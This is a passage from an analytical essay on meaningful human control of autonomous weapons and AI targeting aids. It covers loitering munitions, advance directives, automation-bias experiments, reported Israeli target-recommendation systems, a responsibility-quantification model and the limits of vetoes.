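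3. Track: the compound doesn't move, so there is little to do.
4. Target: lawyers and other specialists have already checked the strike against the rules, and the weather rules out a fresh estimate of the damage.
5. Engage: the computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot authorises the release, and the bombs steer themselves by GPS.
6. Assess: the pilot can't see much of the result, and ground forces may have to inspect it.

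The pilot is a human in the loop by any definition, yet can verify almost nothing. Ekelhof concludes that the debate focuses too much on the person operating the weapon, and that control is spread across the organisation that planned the strike. This seems to describe modern air war accurately, and it undermines the idea that control would be lost without a pilot.

The comparison has a weak point, because somebody chose the compound in Ekelhof's case, while planners who send an autonomous weapon choose a target profile and an area, and nobody chooses the particular object it hits. Spreading control also makes it harder to trace responsibility to one person, since one specialist estimates the damage, another gives legal approval, and an engineer at the manufacturer knows when the sensor fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would still want one person who understands the weapon and accepts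 responsibility for what it does.

Umbrello tries to combine the two accounts. He distinguishes an operational level of control, where planners set the constraints, from a design level, where engineers make the weapon respond to the reasons of the people who will use it. Each level fails without the other, because planners set poor constraints if they don't understand the weapon, and engineers can't build in the right responses if they don't know the missions. He therefore wants military planners on the design teams. He also argues that a commander with a kill switch lacks meaningful control if they can't understand why the weapon acts as it does. He thinks that when both levels work, even "full" autonomy is unproblematic and may increase human control.

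He admits that control at the operational level may not be enough for ground-based weapons, because they will often meet situations that change after planning. He suggests that states should regulate air, ground and naval weapons separately. But the same concern applies to a drone that searches for a target for hours, since the scene below it changes too.

### Directives and command

If a person makes the decision before launch, it might help to record it formally. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. The directive is meant for three kinds of system for which live supervision is a poor use of a person: those too fast to follow, those so slow that a person stops paying attention, and large groups of machines operating in parallel.

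Devitt's remedy is to change the system's speed in rehearsal. People would watch a fast system slowed down in simulation, so they could work through each decision, and a slow one sped up. Exercises and trials would follow. The commander would then authorise a set of future actions, with expert advice and without time pressure, and investigators could compare what the weapon did with what the directive allowed. Devitt leaves the legal content to others.

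This would give tracing some substance, since a commander who had gone through the process could hardly claim not to know what the weapon does. The medical analogy is weaker, because patients write directives about their own bodies, whereas a control directive mostly affects other people, who have not agreed to it. A doctor at the bedside can also notice when the patient's situation differs from the one in the document.

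*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) builds instead on "mission command", a military tradition that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, its end state and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues argue that "control" implies micromanagement and suits machines with little autonomy. They expect the human role to shift from controlling to commanding as machines become more capable. In the Australian doctrine they use, a commander delegates execution but keeps responsibility, authority and accountability.

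Mission command describes the commander's side well, but it works because a lieutenant knows what the order is for, can hold fire when carrying it out would defeat that purpose, and answers for what they do. A weapon has a target profile, which contains much less than an understanding of the order's purpose, and nobody can hold the weapon accountable. Hepworth and colleagues list the principles of mission command and ask whether machines can meet them, and for several the answer is "Yes and No". Until machines can fully meet those principles, a commander who sends a weapon in place of a lieutenant has to anticipate whatever the lieutenant would have noticed.

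### A weapon sent against radars

In a hypothetical case, an air force commander launches a loitering munition to clear a route for the force's aircraft. The munition searches an area ten kilometres by ten for up to two hours. It carries one small warhead and homes in on the radio emissions of a single type of air-defence radar. It has no data link, so nobody can redirect it. If it finds no target in that time, it disarms itself and comes down in open ground. Before launch, the commander's staff study recent images of three known radar sites and see no civilians near them.

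The commander has fixed the kind of target, the area, the time, the warhead and the number of weapons. The commander has also made the legal judgement that, across the whole area and for the full two hours, the expected harm to civilians would not be excessive. The weapon selects which radar to strike, when and from which direction. If the enemy switches on a fourth radar that the staff did not know about, the weapon may well attack it.

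Forty minutes after launch, an ambulance parks beside one of the radars. The radar starts transmitting and the weapon dives. The ambulance doesn't alter the radio signal, so the strike goes ahead. In the feedback formula given earlier, the goal r is a hit on the radar, and the loop suppresses disturbances such as wind. The ambulance isn't a disturbance, because it doesn't affect anything the loop measures. Improving the loop would only make the weapon more likely to hit the radar, even with the ambulance beside it.

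The weapon has the right target, since the radar was lawful throughout, but the harm to be expected from hitting it has changed. An attacker who learned of the ambulance would have to reconsider the strike and call it off if that harm had become excessive. Here nobody learns of it, and nobody could intervene if they did. The commander could have considered the ambulance only as a possibility, before launch.

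For Wood, the commander was in control provided that they understood the weapon and knew that something like this might happen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably say that tracing holds, on the same condition, but that tracking fails, unless the commander had good grounds for thinking that ambulances don't go to such places. Umbrello would want to know whether the damage estimate covered medical traffic, and whether the designers had made clear to the planners that the weapon can't detect vehicles. These answers are compatible. Wood is right that there is somebody to answer for the strike, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven identify what went wrong in it. (Whether a court could convict the commander is a separate matter.)

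A weapon could be given a camera and a rule, for example to break off its attack if a vehicle with a red cross is within 50 metres of the target. This would spare some ambulances, but it would not protect a private car carrying wounded people and would not work well in fog. An enemy who learned of the rule could also protect every radar by parking a marked van beside it.

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) raises the difficulty that reasons weighed against each other don't always favour a single course of action. Even perfect sensors would not remove this difficulty. Suppose the radar is guiding missiles towards an aircraft with a crew of five, and there are two patients in the ambulance. Careful commanders could disagree about whether to strike. A weapon needs a threshold, so somebody has to settle the disagreement in advance, without knowing who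 will be in the aircraft or the ambulance. It is unclear what "tracking the relevant reasons" would mean in such a case.

### Limits are only as good as the forecast

The ambulance example illustrates the most serious practical objection, that a limit on area or time protects civilians only if the commander can predict what will be inside it. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) presents a framework in which knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. In this framework, knowledge and limits together make the weapon's effects predictable. If the knowledge is poor, because of weak training, too much trust in the machine or ignorance of the area, the limits don't make those effects predictable.

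Some invented numbers show how quickly a forecast can go stale. Suppose the staff see that a radar site is clear at the moment of launch, and that in any ten-minute period there is a 2 per cent chance that a protected vehicle arrives and stays. If each period is independent of the others, the chance that one is there after n periods is

P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The risk is 2 per cent after ten minutes, about 11 per cent after an hour, and about 22 per cent after two hours. Halving the time limit roughly halves the risk at the end of the flight, so the limit is a real form of control. But the commander has to know the ten-minute risk accurately. If it is 5 per cent instead of 2, the risk after two hours is about 46 per cent, and a launch that looked acceptable may not have been.

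The calculation also assumes that vehicles arrive at random, but in war they often don't. If the commander launches several weapons and the first wounds a radar crew, an ambulance is likely to come, and the second weapon then arrives at a site the first has changed. An enemy may also move radars into a town once it has learned how the weapons work.

This restricts where Wood's argument applies but does not refute it, since he says himself that responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time. Two hours may be safe over open sea with no civilian shipping, but ten minutes may be too long beside a hospital road. The 2018 ICRC blog post draws much the same conclusion, that attackers can sometimes meet their duties by relying on an autonomous weapon and at other times need a good deal of direct human involvement.

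### The assumption of good faith

Wood assumes that states and soldiers are at least trying to comply with the law. He argues that if we assume bad faith, no rules will matter and there is no point in discussing control.

That seems too hasty, because most of the people rules are for are neither conscientious experts nor war criminals. A tired commander may reuse yesterday's search area. A unit that keeps missing mobile radars may double the area, then double it again, without anyone intending to break the law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon listed six things a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders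 will manage all this just because a procedure requires it, and they cite research suggesting that people who rely on computers can come to feel less responsible for the results.

Wood's theory also has no point at which limits become too loose to count. Under the theory, confining a weapon to a hundred square kilometres for two hours differs from confining it to a whole province for a month only in how tightly the commander's will constrains the outcome. The Red Cross, which has seen military practice loosening, wants states to agree on limits so that users can control the weapons' effects. Such limits would support Wood's argument because they wouldn't depend on each commander's restraint. Devitt's directives could also help if someone other than the commander had to approve any change to them.

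### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky, who raise the last objection, grant nearly all of Wood's argument. They suppose that autonomous weapons obey the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, and argue that something is still lost. They start from George Orwell's story about the Spanish Civil War. Orwell was entitled to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along the top of a trench, but he didn't, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands.

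Heller points out that soldiers also feel anger and fear, but this doesn't refute Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, which rests on choice rather than compassion. A soldier may hold fire out of pity, on a whim, or for no reason anyone could give. The law of war permits this restraint because it allows attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. A weapon that strikes whatever matches its profile would use force to the full extent the law allows, against every lawful target it finds. The people facing it would also lose the hope that somebody might decide to spare them, a hope that Shany and Shereshevsky connect to human dignity.

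A defender of limits can partly answer this objection. Commanders can show restraint before launch, for instance by excluding radars near villages even where an attack would be lawful, or by not launching at all. With missiles and long-range artillery, they already can't change their minds after firing. But a commander can't plan for the man with the trousers, who was saved by a detail nobody would think to put in a target profile. The objection is therefore much stronger against weapons that target people than against weapons that target radars, though it still has some force there because radars have crews.

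Shany and Shereshevsky don't treat this argument as decisive. They accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh the loss, and that the argument would weaken if machines learned to show restraint, though they see little sign that states are planning this. They would require a state reviewing a new weapon to show that the weapon is likely to improve compliance with the law by enough to make up for the loss. This is stricter than Heller's test, under which a weapon only has to do as well as soldiers.

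Shany and Shereshevsky also disagree with Wood about decision-support software. Wood thinks that a person who defers to a machine's recommendation has stopped acting as an agent. They reply that deferring is still a choice, and that a soldier under pressure to approve a target can still refuse. Wood asks whose judgement led to the strike, while they ask whether anyone could have called it off. An operator who approves a target after a few seconds' thought may therefore fail Wood's test and pass theirs. However, the formal power to refuse won't protect many people if operators hardly ever use it.

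## Control exercised by approving machine-recommended targets

An operator who can refuse a recommended target needs some way to tell which recommendations to refuse. In some systems the operator can watch the original video, call a nearby patrol or read a separate intelligence report. In others the operator sees only a score and a highlighted box, both produced by the software the operator is meant to check. Both kinds of system have a human in the loop, and they can look identical in written descriptions.

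### From the sensor to the approval

Suppose an army is hunting for mobile rocket launchers, which look much like ordinary lorries when they have a tarpaulin over them. One recommendation might go through these steps:

1. A drone films a road, and other sensors record the radio signals there.
2. Software picks out the vehicles in the video and measures features such as length, axle spacing and heat.
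3. A trained model compares these features and signals with past examples and gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1. One lorry gets 0.87.
4. The commander has set the threshold at 0.8, so the software adds the lorry to a list of suggested targets.
5. An analyst's screen shows a still image with a red box around the lorry, its position, its score and the words "probable launcher".
6. The analyst accepts the suggestion, a lawyer reviews the strike and the commander approves it.

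The score is easy to misread. A value of 0.87 means an 87 per cent chance that the lorry is a launcher only if somebody has checked that, in conditions like these, about 87 per cent of vehicles with that score really were launchers. A model trained on desert footage may give the same score to a logging truck in a forest.

The red box, the score and the label all show the same judgement, though they look like three pieces of evidence. The analyst has to look elsewhere for independent information, for instance by opening the full video and seeing that the driver stopped to unload timber, or by asking a patrol that passed the lorry an hour ago. Agreement from a second program adds little evidence if it worked from the same footage.

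An independent check by the analyst can make a large difference. Suppose one lorry in ten on this road is a launcher, and the software flags 90 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of ordinary lorries. Out of 1,000 lorries, it flags 90 launchers and 45 others, so 67 per cent of flagged lorries are launchers. If the analyst checks the flagged lorries independently and as accurately as the software, about 97 per cent of those the analyst approves are launchers. If the analyst simply agrees with the software, the figure stays at 67 per cent, even though a human has approved the strike.

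Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* defends the process on the grounds that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers conduct reviews, and the US Army's targeting manual makes commanders the final authority on targets and acceptable risk. Knowing who approves a target matters for accountability, but the lawyer and the commander add independent checks only if they have information besides the analyst's summary, such as a list of protected sites or a report from a patrol.

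There may also be fewer people to notice a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a product of Project Maven, to find targets with only 20 people. It performed comparably to a targeting cell in the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the work that disappeared was presumably fetching and sorting, but some of those 2,000 people could also have noticed that something was wrong.

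Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that most people imagine the reviewer as someone like the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. Petrov decided not to tell his superiors, and he was right that the alarm was false. Although he didn't know what had gone wrong inside the system, he had other grounds for doubting it. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles reported, and ground radar had not confirmed them. An analyst looking at a lorry that a targeting system has marked with a red box may have no comparable outside information.

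### Experiments on following the machine's advice

Much of the early research on automation bias came from fields such as aviation and medicine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the taper of the wings to judge whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was correct.

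Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their background in AI made a modest difference. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the least background switched after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, people with a moderate amount 25 per cent, and people with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn relate this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

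These rates count every switch, whether the person corrected a mistake or abandoned a correct answer. They show who is easily influenced, but an army would also want to know how often switching was the right decision.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. This time they separated switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one, and used only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could verify the answer from the picture. The civilians switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent.

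Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 18.2 per cent for civilians (95 per cent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and 8.3 per cent for cadets (4.4 to 12.1). Even these rates may understate the danger, because wrong advice can only mislead someone who started with the right answer. In practice rounds, the civilians were right 52 per cent of the time and the cadets 77 per cent. If they did about as well in the real rounds, wrong advice misled civilians in roughly a third of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and cadets in roughly a tenth.

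The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians. This suggests that the cadets paid attention to evidence of reliability, as an army should want them to.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may be responsible, but they say they can't prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain the gap. They took part three years apart, while AI tools were becoming commonplace, the civilians came from nine countries, and West Point selects its students. Nobody in the experiment was exhausted or afraid, so 8 per cent is probably optimistic for a targeting cell working through the night.

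Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much higher rates in an experiment designed to make people unsure of themselves. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then gave a final answer and decided whether to fire a missile, having been reminded that mistakes could kill children.

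In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed it in 67.3 per cent. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect. Participants were less likely to reverse an answer that had been correct, so they were still using some judgement of their own.

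Participants had some reason to defer to this robot. They doubted their own memory and never learned whether the robot had been right, though it had told them it could make mistakes. In the online experiment, they rated its competence at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

Their one clue to the adviser's reliability was how often it disagreed with them. If you are right 72 per cent of the time and your adviser disagrees with you half the time, the adviser must be guessing, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to yours. A good adviser would disagree less often. Hardly anyone would notice the pattern over 12 rounds, but an army could detect it across thousands of reviews if its analysts recorded their own judgement before seeing the software's.

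Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military identification, so the figures of 58 and 67 per cent are not a forecast for trained analysts. But the finding that high stakes don't by themselves make people sceptical still applies.

Advice can also shift judgements about values, where there is no correct answer to check. For *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to the reverse. After they answered, their assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 49 per cent of those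 with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 changed again, including 16 who returned to their first answer. Since every cadet received advice, some may have changed their answer only because the researchers asked them again.

Human and machine advisers had about the same influence in both studies of cadets. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which armies have always had to manage. Software mostly changes the scale of the problem. A human analyst who can't tell a launcher from a logging truck misleads one team, but a model with the same weakness causes the same errors in every team that uses it.

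### When people distrust a good aid

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from the machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgement.

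Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was also far more common than automation bias in their own experiment, at 45.1 per cent of rounds for civilians and 44.4 per cent for cadets. These figures are doubtful because the researchers counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it, which seems to include everyone who was already right and kept their answer. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so a rate of 45 per cent would mean that people rejected it nine times out of ten. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment provides reasonably good evidence that cadets follow bad advice less often than civilians, but not that people mostly ignore good advice.

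When a machine is nearly always right, people stop checking its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

The result may still be fewer mistakes overall. Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, so 50 bad strikes go ahead. An improved version makes only 20 wrong recommendations, but the reviewers now trust it and catch just two, so 18 bad strikes go ahead. Civilians are safer even though the reviewers now contribute little, unless the army responds by striking more targets.

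People who want human review mainly because it prevents errors should prefer the improved version, but those who want it because a person ought to decide who dies have reason to be uneasy. Much of the debate about decision support conflates these two purposes. Evidence about automation bias is more directly relevant to preventing errors.

### Whether a reviewer can know what the model is computing

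An analyst may check a recommended target thoroughly and still not know why the software chose it. In *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argues that this is enough to make human control illusory, because we are relying on people to oversee systems whose inner workings we don't really understand. Maoz calls the problem an "intention gap". Reviewers don't know what the system is calculating, so they can't tell whether it matches what they want.

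Two models could put the same red box around the same lorry for different reasons. One responds to the outline of launch rails under the tarpaulin. The other responds to fresh tyre tracks, because launchers in its training footage usually stood next to them, much as the classifier described earlier relied on snow to identify wolves. The analyst thinks the lorry could well be a launcher and agrees with both. The difference becomes visible only when the second model also marks a farmer's lorry in a muddy field.

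Having the software explain its choices may not help much. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a direct response to Maoz, gives the best reply in its title. It discusses a strike on a school in the 2026 Iran campaign that, according to a preliminary US military investigation, relied on outdated intelligence, although publicly available satellite images showed a sports field beside the building. Someone with a recent image could have caught that mistake without understanding the inside of a model. Similarly, engineers can expose the tyre-track model's flaw by showing it launchers on tarmac and farm lorries in mud, without finding out how it represents either.

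Defenders of military AI add that people are opaque too. A writer in War on the Rocks, a defence website, observes that people who demand to see inside the black box assume that superiors understand the decisions of humans on the ground well. According to a 2025 article in War Room, which the US Army War College publishes, people value intuition even though they can't explain how it produces its answers, and it is probably not as good as they suppose.

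Commanders can't see into their subordinates' heads, but armies have ways of checking whether an order has been understood. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, describe the "confirmation briefing", in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and explain how they plan to carry out their tasks. A commander can also question some AI systems, but a fluent answer from a lieutenant is better evidence of understanding, because we know a good deal about how people who give such answers go on to behave.

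Lauren Kahn, who worked on both of the aircraft experiments, agrees with Maoz about the phrase but disagrees about the remedy. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) says that placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. But she thinks armies are unusually well placed to use such systems responsibly, because they can test equipment thoroughly and control how their people train and work. She cites the US Navy, which tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer is more reliable at that moment than even an excellent pilot.

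The catapult is an easy case because each launch is much like the last and the carrier isn't trying to deceive the aircraft. Engineers can test a target-recognition model only in conditions they anticipate, and an enemy has good reason to create ones they didn't. Testing therefore answers Maoz more fully for a familiar type of target in familiar surroundings than for a new war.

How much control approval provides also depends on whether anyone can check the individual recommendation. If the software identifies a lorry as a launcher, someone may be able to look under the tarpaulin. If it classifies a man as a member of an armed group because his phone contacts resemble those of known members, the reviewer may have nothing to check except the score. It then becomes crucial to know what the model is actually responding to.

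### Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

The most disputed example of this second kind of recommendation comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues name two Israeli decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, which the army has used to recommend targets and to search large databases of suspected combatants.

The best-known allegations about Lavender come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published them in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner site, Local Call. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000. They said that early in the war the army checked a sample, found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time, and approved wide use of its lists. Officers said they might then spend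 about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. One described his own contribution as no more than a stamp of approval.

The Israeli army rejected this account and said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful.

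Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, also think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected Israel's rules of engagement, meaning the levels of confidence its commanders were prepared to accept.

Without records of the reviews, outsiders can only weigh anonymous testimony against an official denial, and a rule requiring verification doesn't establish how carefully officers carried it out. But Kahn and colleagues' explanation is less reassuring than it may sound, because if commanders chose the score above which a name could become a target, they made the most important decision about everyone above that score at once. Wood defends this kind of control, which sets limits in advance, but it would leave the officer at the screen with little to decide even if the officer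 spent ten minutes on each name.

The reported figures, if they are right, also show how little a check can achieve when the reviewer knows almost nothing independently. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. An error rate of 10 per cent would put 3,700 people on the list by mistake. Making sure that the target is a man would catch a case in which a woman was using a suspect's phone, but it would do nothing for a man who happened to share a militant's nickname. (Haste makes all of this worse, and a writer in War Room (2026) expects people who have to keep up with machines to bundle decisions together and defer too readily.)

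### Measuring what the reviewer adds

Data could, in principle, show whether the officer who called himself a stamp of approval was right. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose measuring how well everything the automation supplied in each case, including its recommendation, predicts whether a strike takes place. If the prediction is perfect, the human made no difference; otherwise, the human's choices must account for what can't be predicted.

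The mathematics uses entropy, which measures uncertainty. Let Z be the outcome, either a strike or no strike, and let p be the probability of a strike. Then

H(Z) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 if the two outcomes are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain. Let Y stand for everything the automation supplies: its measurements, its analysis and its recommendation. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows Y. The human's share of responsibility is the ratio of the two:

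Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

"Responsibility" here means causal influence on the outcome, not blame. Douer and Meyer warn that an operator may bear full legal responsibility for an outcome they did very little to cause.

Suppose that strikes and non-strikes are equally common, and that the operator departs from the aid's advice in a share q of cases, whichever way the advice goes. H(Z) is then 1, and the score becomes

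Resp(Z) = −q·log₂ q − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

An operator who always follows the aid scores 0, one who departs from it in 1 per cent of cases scores 0.08, and one who departs from it in 10 per cent scores 0.47.

The formula does not account for whether the departures are sensible. In the table below, the aid recommends a strike half the time, and one in ten of its recommendations to strike is wrong, as is one in ten of its recommendations not to strike.

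| Operator | Recommendations overridden | Score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 0% | 0 | 10% |
| Overrides at random | 1% | 0.08 | 10.8% |
| Overrides at random | 10% | 0.47 | 18% |
| Overrides exactly the aid's mistakes, from independent information | 10% | 0.47 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 | 90% |

Random overrides score as well as informed ones. The operator who rolls a ten-sided die gets the same 0.47 as the one who catches every mistake, and the one who tosses a coin gets the maximum score. If an army set its reviewers a target for this score, they could meet it by rejecting strikes arbitrarily.

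Some careful operators would also score badly. Suppose an operator has learned that the aid is unreliable when its confidence is below 0.9, and so rejects every such recommendation. This may prevent many bad strikes, but the operator scores 0, because the confidence figure is part of Y and anyone who knows Y can predict what the operator will do. The formula doesn't measure the judgement the operator used to choose the rule.

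The score also depends on which cases are included. Reviewers often see only the targets that the software recommends. If someone calculates the score from those targets alone, and counts only the recommendation as Y, then Y is always "strike" and doesn't help predict which strikes the reviewer will reject. The ratio is then 1 for any reviewer who has ever rejected anything. A ministry could use this method to make its reviewers look fully responsible without changing anything they do.

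The measure is therefore better at detecting a rubber stamp than at recognising good review. A score near zero over a representative set of cases, with no sign that the reviewer follows a rule of their own, is strong evidence that the approval step has little effect. To find out whether a reviewer is useful, an army could mix recommendations it knows to be wrong into the queue during exercises, then count how many wrong and how many good recommendations the reviewer rejects.

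Douer and Meyer largely avoid the problem of random overrides in their calculations by assuming an ideal reviewer, who makes the best use of the available information. They describe the human and the machine by their sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell targets from non-targets. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, the human share is below 20 per cent, and when it is more than triple, the share is close to zero. When their sensitivities are equal, the human share is about 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because a poor aid gives the reviewer less reason to depart from their own opinion.

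The human share rises again if the reviewer and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are. A reviewer who thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed will have good reason to overrule even an excellent machine. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, the human share is under 10 per cent when both use similar thresholds for a strike, but 40 to 50 per cent when the thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten.

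All of these results assume that the human and the machine observe different, unrelated properties of the target, such as its appearance and its radar signature. This assumption favors the human. An analyst who sees only a red box and a score observes no second property, so the ideal response depends entirely on what the software displays, and the human share is zero however long the analyst looks.

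The model also gives the same score to a person who must approve each strike and to one who can only veto it, because both can decide whether the strike happens. Douer and Meyer note that this leaves out time, since the person with the veto has to use it before the weapon arrives.

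## Control exercised by supervising a weapon and stopping it

A supervisor tries to stop wrong attacks rather than approve each one. In the feedback formula given earlier, pushing against a running loop achieves little, but switching off its correction ends the loop's influence completely. A stop button can therefore give a person real control over a weapon that fires faster than anyone could approve, if they know when to press it and can do so in time. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) treat supervision and intervention as one of three kinds of control that states should combine, along with limits on the weapon and on the environment where it operates. In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp argue that a commander who can't at least turn a weapon off can't be responsible when it goes astray.

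### What a veto needs

A veto depends on four things:

- A signal that something is wrong. If the screen shows only the weapon's own classification of a target, a mistaken weapon looks just like a correct one.
- Time to understand the signal.
- A working link. Jamming, hills or a broken radio can cut it, and the weapon then does whatever its designers chose for that case.
- A safe way to stop. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former fighter pilot, notes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the Global Hawk, a large American drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield when it loses its link. A missile can't do that, and a ship's gun that stops firing at an incoming missile leaves the ship exposed.

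The delays add up. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a target nine kilometres away in 30 seconds. Suppose the video reveals a mistake eight seconds after launch. The operator takes 12 seconds to understand it and half a second to press the button, the command takes two seconds to arrive, and the missile needs three seconds to turn away:

8 + 12 + 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 25.5 seconds

The veto works with 4.5 seconds to spare. If the operator needs 20 seconds to understand the situation, the total rises to 33.5 seconds and the missile has already hit. The half second is Cummings's figure for the lag between seeing a problem and acting on it, even with perfect attention. It hardly matters here because understanding the situation takes much longer.

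Delay is a bigger problem when the operator wants to correct the weapon's aim than when the operator wants to abort. If a correction arrives two seconds late, an object moving at 300 metres a second has moved 600 metres, while a lorry moving at 15 metres a second has moved 30 metres. An order to abort doesn't depend on where the target is, so it remains useful until impact.

Even when each alert leaves plenty of time for review, an operator can receive too many to review properly. Thirty alerts an hour, at three minutes each, require 90 minutes of work. A single operator can cut each review to two minutes, or give 20 alerts the full three minutes and leave the other ten unread. Two operators have 120 minutes between them, which is enough if the alerts are evenly spaced. But if 20 alerts arrive within ten minutes, as they might in a battle, the two operators have only 20 minutes between them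 in that period for an hour of work.

Quiet shifts cause the opposite problem. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that people can't stay alert for long when they have nothing to do but watch. As with recommended targets, people also stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, which she says leaves them less able to take over when it fails.

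A veto also offers very few choices. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as the disturbances demand. In its simplest form, if D disturbances each call for a different response and the regulator has only R responses, the number of different outcomes is at least

D / R

Suppose a supervisor can only let an attack continue or abort it, but faces four possible situations. The best response would be to continue if the target is as expected, wait if a bus is passing it, abort if it has moved next to a hospital, and redirect the weapon if it has locked on to the wrong vehicle. With four situations and two responses, there must be at least two outcomes, so the supervisor can't get the best one every time.

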